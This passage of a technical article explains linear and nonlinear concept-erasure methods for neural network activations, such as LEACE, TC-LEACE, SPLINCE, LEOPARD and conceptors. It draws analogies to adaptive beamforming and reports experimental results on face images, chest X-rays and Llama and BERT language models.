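Suppose a score has mean m₁ when W is 1 and m₀ when W is 0, whatever the value of Z. The proportion of examples with W = 1 differs by b between the two Z groups, so their mean scores differ by b(m₁ − m₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since b is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, so the score's mean carries no information about the task.

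A better eraser can't avoid this. SPLINCE is designed to keep the linear task signal, so it must leave Z linearly readable among examples with the same W. Nonlinear erasure has the same limit. If the edited activations are fully independent of Z but still contain information about W, they must reveal something about Z to anyone who knows W. Researchers in fair classification already knew a version of this result. A classifier's output can't be independent of a protected attribute both overall and within each true class, unless the output is useless or the attribute is unrelated to the class.

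Problems can also arise when the concepts are uncorrelated. If W and Z are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match, the activation alone contains no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can determine Z exactly.

Whether to remove c or g depends on the purpose of the edit. An employer who wants a linear classifier to give men and women the same average score should remove g. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model uses gender beyond what profession already implies should remove c, because removing g would also disturb profession and confound the result. He et al. consider a hospital that shares X-ray activations for diagnosis. They recommend removing only the information about treatment that the diagnosis doesn't already imply, because the recipients are allowed to learn the diagnosis and what it implies.

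### Predicting the cost to the task

He and colleagues also derive how much removing g should lower a linear classifier's AUROC on the task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose the score is normally distributed and that within each Z group its means for W = 1 and W = 0 are Δ standard deviations apart. Guardedness shifts the two Z groups relative to each other by bΔ. If b > 0, a positive example with Z and a negative example without Z are then (1 − b)Δ apart on average, while a positive example without Z and a negative example with Z are (1 + b)Δ apart. The AUROC for each kind of pair is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

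In the professor example, a separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92 within each gender. The AUROC drops to 0.61 between male professors and women who are not professors, and rises to 0.99 between female professors and men who are not professors. The rise barely helps the overall AUROC, because pairs of the first kind are 81 times as common. If the edit changes nothing else, the overall AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.67.

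The prediction needs only the unedited activations and the labels, so an editor can estimate the damage in advance. He and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses. They used four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, and the magnitude of b ranged from 0 to 0.684 across the pairs. The strongest pair was smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the concept to remove.

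After LEACE, comparisons across the Z groups lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by an average of 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the model. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039. The advance prediction was off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92–96% of the variation between pairs. The prediction doesn't carry over to nonlinear classifiers. Small neural networks lost much less than predicted because they could still use the task information that LEACE had made unavailable to linear classifiers.

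### Task-conditional LEACE

To remove c instead of g, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It computes the covariance between x and Z separately for W = 0 and W = 1, then finds the smallest affine edit that sets both covariances to zero. For two yes/no labels, the edit removes at most two directions. Fitting the edit requires both labels for every example, but applying it requires no labels.

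The additive model shows how this relates to signal cancellation. (This link is a derivation from the published formula.) Both covariances point along c, so the edit is P = I − cwᵀ, where w is the MVDR filter with response 1 to c. Let a be the rate of Z among examples with W minus its rate among those without. Because W and Z are correlated, the filter can lower its output power by responding negatively to the task. With little noise its output approaches Z − aW, apart from a constant. Subtracting c times this output leaves

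x′ = (t + ac)W

Each example keeps the average amount of the concept for its task class and loses only the example's deviation from that average. The filter has cancelled the part of Z that is shared with W, just as the MVDR beamformer cancels a signal that is correlated with an echo. This would be a failure in an array, but it is useful in the edit because whatever the filter cancels from its output stays in the activation.

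The 19,237 X-rays, from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, are a demanding test. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, the concept to remove is a chest tube, and b is about 0.77. The activations come from RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays. All values in the table are AUROCs on patients whose images were not used for fitting.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
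| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube against neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of linear and network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube over all images, better of linear and network | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

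TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear classifier's loss under LEACE. Comparisons across the two tube groups caused 73% of the total LEACE loss, or 0.128 (third row). The advance prediction was 0.146, slightly too high because guardedness holds only approximately on new patients. Before the edit, the linear classifier detected collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it detected them much less easily in those patients than in untreated ones, as expected from the shift between the groups.

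On images without any tube, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE, so keeping the shortcut does not explain all of TC-LEACE's improvement.

A neural network can still detect the tube after either edit. TC-LEACE scores worse than LEACE in the last row, but it is meant to preserve the association between the tube and the diagnosis, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

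The linear results for patients with the same diagnosis reflect both the conflict described by the theorem and sampling error. To separate the two, He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same activations they later attacked. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The conflict therefore has a measurable but modest effect here.

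Sampling error is the main weakness of TC-LEACE. It has to estimate a 768-dimensional direction for each diagnosis, and for images without a collapsed lung it has about 100 tube images to estimate from. In that group, a linear attacker did better on new patients after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

TC-LEACE helps less on CelebA, where most associations are weak. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across groups. In the weakest third, it increased the loss by less than 0.001, perhaps because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE therefore seems worth using when the association is strong and the rarest combination has plenty of examples. Otherwise, LEACE is the simpler choice.

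He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the mean difference g directly from every example labelled with the concept. In the additive model, this replaces cZ with −btZ. If b and t are large, the concept then makes a bigger difference than before among examples with the same W. This is consistent with the X-ray results, where the neural network's AUROC for finding the tube among images with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 after the subtraction.

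### SPLINCE as the correlation rises

SPLINCE removes g but keeps the activation's covariance with the task. Holstege and colleagues tested whether that helps as the labels for g and the task become more closely associated. In one experiment, they removed gender from the activations of a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise professors from biographies. In another, they removed information about which language an online comment was in (English, German or French) while keeping information about whether it was toxic.

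For each data set, they drew samples with increasingly strong associations. They then edited the model's final embeddings, refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and measured its accuracy on test data without the association. They also recorded accuracy for the worst combination of task and concept, such as female professors, because a classifier that relies on the association fails there first. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and plain projection grew on both measures in both data sets.

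By the theorem of Holstege and colleagues, a classifier refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after all three edits. A penalty on large weights can make the predictions differ, because the classifier may need much larger weights after one edit than after another. LEACE tends to shrink the task signal relative to the rest of the activation, so a classifier needs large weights to use it. SPLINCE lets the classifier use that signal with smaller weights, though it preserves no more task information than LEACE does.

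The results of He and colleagues agree with this. When they standardised the inputs and refitted linear classifiers with a light penalty on the X-rays, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC.

### Stereotypes and facts in Llama models

A language model's output layer is usually frozen, so the choice of edit should matter more there. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the stereotype while keeping the facts.

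Each value in the table is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when one score rises by one unit and the other stays fixed, so 1 means no effect. The plain projection results are from SAL, an erasure method that reduces to plain projection when there is a single label.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 2 13B, stereotype | Llama 2 13B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
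|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.2 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Plain projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept the factual effect higher than LEACE did in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. Plain projection removed most of the factual effect. Every edit overshot on the stereotype effect, pushing it below 1, so a more stereotypically male job now made "he" slightly less likely. SPLINCE also overshot on the factual effect in both Llama 2 models, raising it well above its original value.

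The same algebra explains both overshoots, if the edit acts directly on the activations that the output layer reads and the two scores are positively correlated. The logarithm of the odds is then a linear function of the activation. Write it as βₛ times the stereotype score plus βf times the factual score, plus a part unrelated to either. After any of the three edits, its covariance with the stereotype score has to be zero:

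βₛ · Var(stereotype) + βf · Cov(stereotype, factual) = 0

If βf is positive, βₛ must be negative, so the odds are below 1. This is the earlier result Pc = −bPt in another form. All nine edited values in the table fall on the predicted side.

SPLINCE must also keep the covariance with the factual score:

βf · Var(factual) + βₛ · Cov(stereotype, factual) = the value before the edit

Before the edit, some of this covariance came from the stereotype. The edit changes βₛ from positive to negative, so βf has to rise to keep the covariance the same. An edit can therefore preserve a covariance exactly and still change the concept's effect. In the additive model for two yes/no concepts, SPLINCE turns t into (t + ac)/(1 − ab). With a and b both 0.8, the denominator is 0.36, which is why the task effect in the earlier table grew to 3.56.

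This explanation is incomplete. The first equation implies that βₛ/βf is the same for all three edits, but in Llama 2 7B it is −0.07 for LEACE and SPLINCE and −0.13 for plain projection. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE lowered the factual effect from 19.02 to 13.43, although the second equation predicts a rise. The equations are exact only on the data used to fit the edit, so sampling error could account for some of these discrepancies.

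The stretching is visible in an experiment on photographs. Holstege and colleagues selected 10,000 CelebA images in which 90% of smiling people and 10% of the others wore glasses, so b was again 0.8. They applied the edits directly to the pixels to remove smiling and keep glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without, which exaggerated the difference it was meant to preserve.

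SPLINCE also helped in a pronoun test. The prompts mentioned two people by profession, such as a mechanic and a clerk, and the task was to identify which one "he" or "she" referred to. The edit removed information about whether the correct answer matched the stereotype and kept information about the profession. In two of the three Llama models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits, and the gain was especially large when the correct answer went against the stereotype.

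### Keeping the task's own direction

All of these language-model edits were at the last layer. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they acknowledge that prioritizing keeping the covariance over keeping the edit small can distort the activations. They also have no theory of when keeping the covariance is the right goal.

The filter's length may be part of the problem. In the example with b = 0.8, SPLINCE's filter has length 3.56, which gives a white noise gain of 12.7. Refitting a linear classifier can compensate for stretched activations, but the nonlinear layers after a middle layer are frozen and can't adjust.

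Protecting t instead of the covariance with the task would avoid the stretching in this example. Holstege and colleagues note that their method can preserve any direction other than g. An editor could estimate t by comparing examples with and without W inside each Z group and averaging the two differences. In the example, the filter with response 1 to g and 0 to t is (1, 0), which has length 1. The task keeps its original effect, and the concept still makes a difference of 0.8 among examples with the same W, as the theorem requires. Nobody appears to have tested this variant, and the estimate of t would depend on the same rare combinations that limit TC-LEACE.

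## Choosing how wide and how deep to cut

A null at a single direction fails if the jammer moves away from that direction or transmits over a wide band of frequencies. *Synthesis of Antenna Patterns with Prescribed Nulls* (Steyskal, 1982) explains that an antenna's pattern depends on frequency, so a wide-band source appears to cover a range of angles. An edit that deletes one direction g has the same weakness if gender adds a slightly different vector in biographies than in dialogue.

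### Three ways to widen a null

Engineers can set both the response and its derivative with respect to angle to zero at the interferer. If the interferer then drifts by a small angle δ, the response to it grows as δ², rather than in proportion to δ as it would with a plain null. Each further derivative set to zero flattens the response more and uses another degree of freedom.

Steyskal calculated how much different nulls lower the gain towards the wanted source in an array of 21 antennas. A plain null lowered it by 0.06 dB, a null with one derivative by 0.11 dB and a null with two derivatives by 0.59 dB. Three neighbouring nulls, which use as many degrees of freedom as a null with two derivatives, lowered it by 0.55 dB and gave somewhat less cancellation over a wider range.

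Widening the cut can also deepen it. With 41 antennas, four evenly spaced nulls lowered the response across a narrow sector by 30 dB. Eight nulls at the same spacing lowered it by 51 dB across a sector more than twice as wide, with a loss of only 0.15 dB towards the wanted source. Steyskal found this surprising. The loss is small because the sector lies well away from the wanted source and neighbouring angles have similar steering vectors, so a few constraints cover many angles.

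Eigenvector constraints exploit this similarity. In the method Van Veen and Buckley describe, the engineer samples many steering vectors from the region, stacks them in a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. The resulting singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the stacked vectors' squared length they account for. The engineer constrains only the leading ones, which gives the smallest mean squared error over the region for that number of constraints. In one example, ten such constraints fix the response to a wanted source over an octave of frequencies, leaving 70 of the filter's 80 weights free.

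The third approach changes the covariance instead of the constraints. Mailloux (1995), in *Covariance-Matrix Augmentation to Produce Adaptive Array Pattern Troughs*, modified the measured covariance so that the filter forms a trough around every interferer at once. Michael Zatman published a related method in the same year, and Guerci (1999), in *Theory and application of covariance matrix tapers for robust adaptive beamforming*, brought several such techniques together under the name covariance matrix taper. A taper multiplies each entry of S by its own factor. For sensors i and j, Ollila and Breloy (2021), in *Regularized Tapered Sample Covariance Matrix*, give the factor used for broadening nulls as

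sin((i − j)Δ) / ((i − j)Δ)

The same factor appears if each interferer's phase step between adjacent sensors varies uniformly over a range of ±Δ. The filter therefore nulls the whole range, even if the interferers did not move while the array recorded the data.

A taper uses degrees of freedom even though it adds no constraints. With two sensors, an interferer's covariance has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to twice its power. A taper with Δ = 0.5 radians splits this into two eigenvalues, 1.96 and 0.04 times the interferer's power. If the interferer is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the smaller eigenvalue is still 41 times the noise power, and suppressing that component takes a second degree of freedom. If it is only ten times as strong, the smaller eigenvalue is below the noise power and the filter hardly responds to that component.

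Real movement has the same effect. Joseph Guerci and Jamie Bergin, in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Adaptive Sensor Array Processing (ASAP) Workshop* (1999), consider an airborne radar in which echoes from the ground ideally fill 29 of 224 dimensions. When the reflecting objects move, some of the power spreads into other dimensions, and a filter that cancels only 29 leaves interference behind. Guerci and Bergin estimate the strongest directions from a small sample, then use a taper to supply the weaker ones. In their simulations, this still worked when the taper was set for 50% too much or too little movement.

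A broad null can also be shallow. Cao, Guo and colleagues report in *Adaptive Null Broadening Algorithm Based on Sidelobes Cancellation* that existing tapers lose a lot of null depth against strong interferers that stray far from their expected angle.

### Concepts with more than one direction

Tapers, like spatial smoothing, rely on the order of the sensors, so they don't carry over to activations. Eigenvector constraints can be applied to activations by estimating the concept's direction separately in several contexts, stacking the results and deleting the leading k singular vectors. Task-conditional LEACE does something similar with one context for each of the two values of the task label, but deletes every direction it finds. If the direction changes with something measurable, such as position in the text, the difference between an early and a late estimate can replace the derivative.

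Suppose an editor measures gender in four equally common kinds of text and finds these directions:

- biographies: (1, 0.4, 0.1)
- news: (1, 0.4, −0.1)
- fiction: (1, −0.4, 0.1)
- dialogue: (1, −0.4, −0.1)

Each g is 22 degrees from their average, (1, 0, 0). Let H be the average of ggᵀ over the four contexts. Here H is diagonal, with entries 1, 0.16 and 0.01, so the singular vectors are the three axes. If gender's amplitude has the same variance in every context, dividing each entry by their total, 1.17, gives the share of gender's variance along that axis. The last column shows the effect on profession, a concept to keep, if its direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6).

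| Directions deleted | Gender variance left | Depth | Length left of profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | −8.4 dB | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9% | −20.7 dB | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0% | exact null | 0 |

Deleting the first direction would appear completely successful in a pooled test. If every kind of text has the same proportion of men and women, the pooled difference of means is (1, 0, 0), and after the edit no linear probe trained on all four kinds together can beat a constant guess. A probe trained on biographies alone would still find a difference of (0, 0.4, 0.1), about 38% as long as the difference for biographies before the edit. A nonlinear layer could also use this remaining difference, since it can detect that a text is a biography and then apply the right sign to the second entry.

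Deleting a second direction fixes most of this, but it also removes 40% of profession's length. As with protected directions, the number of dimensions matters less than which concepts lie along them.

When choosing k, an editor should keep only directions that appear in both halves when the labelled examples are split in two, because errors from finite data also produce singular vectors. Singular values of the raw directions measure what a frozen layer could still receive, but to guard against a retrained probe, the editor should whiten the directions before computing the decomposition.

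### How many dimensions a concept fills

How wide and how deep to cut depends on what reads the activation. Hiding a concept with K classes from linear classifiers on pooled data requires deleting at most K − 1 dimensions, so a binary gender label requires deleting one. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compared narrow and wide linear cuts on seven character traits, including optimism and humour, in three language models. Before any edit, a newly trained probe identified the trait with a balanced accuracy of 89.3%. Deleting one direction with LEACE reduced this to 66.3%, and deleting 20 with INLP reduced it to 66.9%. Deleting 20 random directions left it at 89.1%.

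The extra 19 directions therefore didn't help. Neither method reached the 50% expected by chance, but that doesn't show that the traits fill more dimensions, because each edit was fitted to only 120 examples, far too few for models with thousands of dimensions.

Razdan and Balamurugan also computed the differences between paired activations with and without each trait. In all 21 combinations of model and trait, these differences spread over more directions than the activations with the trait did. This would be consistent with a trait direction that changes from question to question. But each difference also contains unrelated variation from both activations, so we can't infer from this result how many dimensions belong to the trait.

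Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers requires a much wider cut. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which learns a plain projection onto r dimensions by density matching. It aims to give all classes the same distribution after the projection, not just the same mean. LEOPARD measures the difference between two distributions by comparing the average similarity of points within each class with that of points from different classes. Similarity is a Gaussian function of distance, so the measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD uses gradient descent to search for the r dimensions in which the measure is smallest.

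In practice, matching whole distributions left strong linear differences, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried running a version of LEACE first. For a given r, this usually made the concept harder to recover. The table shows their results for gender in BERT representations of biographies. The probe is a small neural network, and always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear editing methods.

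| Edit | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | not a projection | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | not a projection | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Hiding gender from a neural network required deleting 618 dimensions, which lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. This count doesn't measure how many dimensions gender fills, because a projection can remove a difference in spread only by deleting the whole direction, along with everything else in it. Gender and profession are also correlated in these biographies, so an edit that makes the distributions for the two genders equal must lose some information about profession, however many dimensions it deletes.

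Correlation can't explain the loss in a second data set, which consists of tweets balanced between two dialects of English and between happy and sad messages. Keeping 15 dimensions lowered a probe's accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, but also lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM's nonlinear edit hid dialect better, at 53.7%, and preserved sentiment better, at 73.9%. The restriction to projections is probably why so much sentiment accuracy was lost here. On word embeddings, by contrast, the combined method hid gender slightly better than FaRM and KRaM and preserved similarities between words better.

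A less extreme cut may be enough for fairness. When the combined method kept 350 dimensions of the biographies, a neural network trained on the result got 72.7% of professions right, compared with 79.5% without the edit. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.156 to 0.104. Keeping only 250 lowered accuracy further without narrowing the gap any more.

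### How deep a beamformer cuts

An optimum beamformer rarely makes an exact null. Steyskal notes that maximising the signal-to-noise ratio gives true nulls only if the jammers are infinitely strong, and otherwise produces "shallow dips". In one of Van Veen and Buckley's examples, two interferers are 30 and 40 dB above the noise, and the stronger one gets the deeper null.

The MVDR filter's response to a neighbour of power q, given earlier as ρ/(1 + q(1 − ρ²)), follows this pattern. The response doesn't reach zero for any finite q, because close to an exact null, deepening the null further removes almost no interference but still adds noise. For strong interferers, a tenfold increase in power deepens the null by about 20 dB, so the strongest interferer leaves the least power in the output.

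A source's spread also limits how deep the cut can be. Van Veen and Buckley explain that a filter with finitely many weights generally can't completely cancel a source that spans a range of directions or frequencies. One adaptive weight is sometimes enough to cancel most of it, but in other cases even many weights cancel little.

### Partial edits

LEACE makes no such trade for the concept it removes. The condition Pg = 0 demands an exact null whatever the damage. A partial edit relaxes the condition by subtracting only a fraction f of the estimated concept:

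P = I − f·gwᵀ

A frozen layer then receives 1 − f of the concept, and the damage to any other concept is multiplied by f. An edit with f = 0.5 removes 75% of the concept's power and does 25% of the squared damage of an exact null. The saving shrinks quickly as the cut deepens. An edit with f = 0.9 cuts the concept by 20 dB but does 81% of that squared damage, so there is little reason to stop at 20 dB.

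Against a retrained probe, a partial edit achieves nothing at all in principle. For any f below 1 the edit has an inverse,

P⁻¹ = I + (f/(1 − f))·gwᵀ

and a probe can absorb this inverse into its weights. Only a penalty on large weights or limited numerical precision gets in the way.

The length of the concept's remaining component is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier can detect the concept. In the earlier example with class means five standard deviations apart, an exact cut aimed one degree off left the concept at −35 dB, and a retrained classifier was right 52% of the time. A perfectly aimed partial edit can also leave the concept at −35 dB, but a retrained classifier would be right 99% of the time. This is because the partial edit shrinks the noise along g together with the concept, while the misaimed cut leaves most of that noise, which masks what remains of the concept.

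### Conceptors

A conceptor applies a partial cut in every direction at once, with a depth that depends on the variance. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, define it as

C = S(S + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where S is the covariance of a set of activations and α is a setting called the aperture. In a direction with variance λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + α⁻²), which is close to 1 for large variances and close to 0 for small ones. Postmus and Abreu use C to pull activations towards a pattern. To move away from the pattern, an editor can use the complement I − C, which represents a logical NOT and multiplies each direction by

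1/(1 + α²λ)

This resembles an optimum beamformer, since the directions with the most power get the deepest cuts. Rearranging the definition gives I − C = α⁻²(S + α⁻²I)⁻¹, so a layer that reads the edited activation along r effectively applies a multiple of (S + α⁻²I)⁻¹r to the original activation. This is the MVDR filter for r with diagonal loading of α⁻², except that its response to r is not scaled back to 1. The complement therefore weakens the signal along r as well as the interference. Multiplying the output by a gain β can restore the response for one layer direction r, but the β required depends on r.

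Razdan and Balamurugan tested how such a gain interacts with the complement. Their edit measures deviations from m, the mean activation when a trait is present:

x′ = m + β(I − C)(x − m)

They fitted C separately for each of the seven traits in two Qwen models and one Llama model, with α = 0.05 and β = 2. The resulting 21 edits were meant to suppress directions that vary when the trait is present, but all of them expanded deviations from m in every direction, by a factor of at least 1.66.

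This is because the full multiplier is β/(1 + α²λ), so with these settings a direction shrinks only if its variance exceeds 400. The largest conceptor eigenvalue in the study, 0.170, corresponds to a variance of about 82. The filter shrank that direction by 17%, but the gain then doubled the result.

Razdan and Balamurugan took both settings from an experiment by Postmus and Abreu on another model, GPT-J. But applying C and applying its complement need different settings. At a small aperture, C removes nearly everything, so it makes sense to follow it with a gain above 1, whereas its complement removes almost nothing, so the same gain just amplifies the activation.

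To test what the conceptor contributed to the model's behaviour, Razdan and Balamurugan compared each edit with a control that kept m and β but set C to zero. On held-out activations for four of the traits, C changed the result by between 0.1% and 7.8% of the distance that the control moved the activation. They then generated 480 pairs of responses and had another language model score how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. Although 285 of the pairs differed in wording, the average difference in score between edit and control ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points across the twelve combinations of model and trait, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

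The experiment gives no evidence that the filter helped suppress the traits, although some of the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect. Differences between the edited and unedited models should not be credited to the filter either, because the control does nearly the same thing. With β = 2 and no conceptor, the edit doubles each activation's distance from the trait's mean.

A larger aperture would have made the filter matter more. Every direction still expanded at α = 0.1, but four of the 21 edits shrank at least one direction at α = 0.2, and all 21 did at α = 2. Directions in which the fitting data didn't vary kept a multiplier of 2 at every aperture. Razdan and Balamurugan didn't generate text at the larger apertures, so nobody knows whether the filter would have suppressed the traits there.

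Another problem is that S describes everything that varies while the trait is present, such as the topic of the text. If the trait is equally strong in all the examples, it contributes only to m, not to S. A conceptor fitted this way may cut deepest into concepts unrelated to the target. The edit is also invertible, and newly trained probes identified the traits with the same balanced accuracy after it as before, 89.3%.

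### Choosing between width and depth

Fitting the conceptor to H, which contains only the concept's own directions, avoids cutting into unrelated variation. It also turns out to be the best compromise for frozen layers, under one assumption. Suppose the other concepts have length 1 and spread evenly over all d dimensions. The average squared damage to them is then the sum of the squared entries of I − P, divided by d. An editor who wants to limit both the damage and the concept variance left can minimise

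tr(PHPᵀ) + c·(sum of the squared entries of I − P)

where c is the amount of concept variance worth leaving in place to avoid deleting one more dimension. Setting the gradient to zero gives P = c(H + cI)⁻¹. This is the complement of a conceptor fitted to H with α² = 1/c and no added gain. It multiplies a direction with concept variance λ by c/(λ + c), so it cuts deeply where λ is much larger than c and barely touches directions where λ is much smaller.

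In the four-context example, c = 0.16 multiplies the three axes by 0.14, 0.5 and 0.94. This does the same average damage as deleting the first axis alone, but leaves 5.8% of gender's variance instead of 14.5%. Cutting deeper along the first axis would help little, because going from −20 dB to an exact null there lowers the remaining variance only from 15.4% to 14.5%. Halving the second axis as well lowers it to 4.3%.

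The wide cut does worse for profession, which lies along the second and third axes. It reduces profession's length to 0.69, while deleting only the first axis leaves that length unchanged. A particular concept can fare worse than the average over evenly spread concepts.

A shallow, wide cut is better when the later layers are frozen, the concept's direction changes between contexts so that several eigenvalues of H exceed c, and no important concept lies along the weaker directions. A deep, narrow cut is better when one eigenvalue dominates or when a concept worth keeping lies close to the weaker directions. If someone may retrain a probe on the edited activations, only exact deletion is enough, and the editor should widen the cut by deleting more directions completely.

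## Applying the edit inside a network

If a beamformer has an exact null at a source, its output contains nothing from that source. The source reaches the sensors only through its steering vector, so no later processing, even nonlinear processing, can recover it. Setting Pg = 0 would likewise completely remove a concept that only added g to the activation. But a concept in a real network can also change how widely the activations scatter, or which other features occur together. The comparison with arrays then no longer holds, because setting Pg = 0 doesn't remove these differences and later layers may be able to use them.

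### What a nonlinear layer can recover

Suppose that after an edit, one entry x of the activation is 1 or −1, equally often, in texts without the concept, and 3 or −3, equally often, in texts with it. Both class means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. But x² is 1 without the concept and 9 with it, so squaring x identifies the concept every time. A network can also identify it using ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. If one ReLU unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to the absolute value of x, which is 1 without the concept and 3 with it.

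Real classes overlap more than this, but small differences in spread add up across entries. If an entry is Gaussian and its standard deviation is 20% larger in one class than in the other, a threshold on its square identifies the class only 54% of the time. With a hundred such independent entries, a threshold on the sum of their squares is right 90% of the time.

Avitan applied LEACE to middle-layer activations from 13 language models processing biographies, then measured how much gender information remained. A newly trained neural network still identified gender with an average accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy fell only to 68.7% when Avitan also deleted the two directions in which the variances for men and women differed most, so most of the remaining gender information was outside those directions.

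*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that even a classifier with linear scores can recover an erased concept. Its example has four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the clusters are equally large and opposite clusters have the same value of the concept, both class means lie at the centre. A four-way classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. Each score is linear in the activation and has the same mean in both classes, but choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step.

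A language model's output layer chooses among thousands of words, so it may be able to recover an erased concept even though it is linear. Some earlier papers argued that its linearity prevents this. For a classifier with two possible outputs, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the decision can't leak the concept if no threshold on a linear score beats guessing. Equal means don't ensure that condition, as the earlier example of a class with a few extreme points showed.

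### Concept scrubbing

After an edit at one layer, later layers can rebuild the concept from the rest of the activation or from other words in the text. For this reason, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited only the final layer in one experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different positions, partly undid an edit at an earlier layer because it could still draw on the unedited positions. *LEACE* instead erases the concept at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

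The experimenter computes the inputs to the first layer for all the fitting texts, fits a LEACE edit to them and applies it. The edited activations then go through the first layer, and the experimenter fits the second edit to that layer's outputs. This continues to the last layer. SPLINCE would be a risky substitute because it sometimes fails in middle layers.

Fitting all the edits on the original model and then switching them on together may fail to remove the concept, although it is simpler. Each edit changes the inputs to every later layer, and so changes the class means and covariance there. For example, the direction that separates nouns from verbs at layer 10 can change once layers 1 to 9 receive edited inputs, and an edit aimed at the old direction then leaves part of the difference. An outdated covariance can make this worse through signal cancellation. Refitting each edit with the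 earlier ones switched on keeps both g and S up to date, but changing an early edit then requires refitting all the later ones.

Refitting takes a lot of storage or computation. Saving every text's activations took up to 500 GB in the *LEACE* experiments. Recomputing them for each layer avoids the storage, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

The experiments removed part of speech from seven language models, using labels from a tagging program. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The random edit deletes as many directions as the concept occupies. SAL is the earlier eraser that ignores the covariance. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

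| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
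| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this. The first conclusion is probably right, but the LEACE figures may be overestimates too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use those frequencies, so some of the increase in error probably arises because later layers receive activations unlike any they were trained on.

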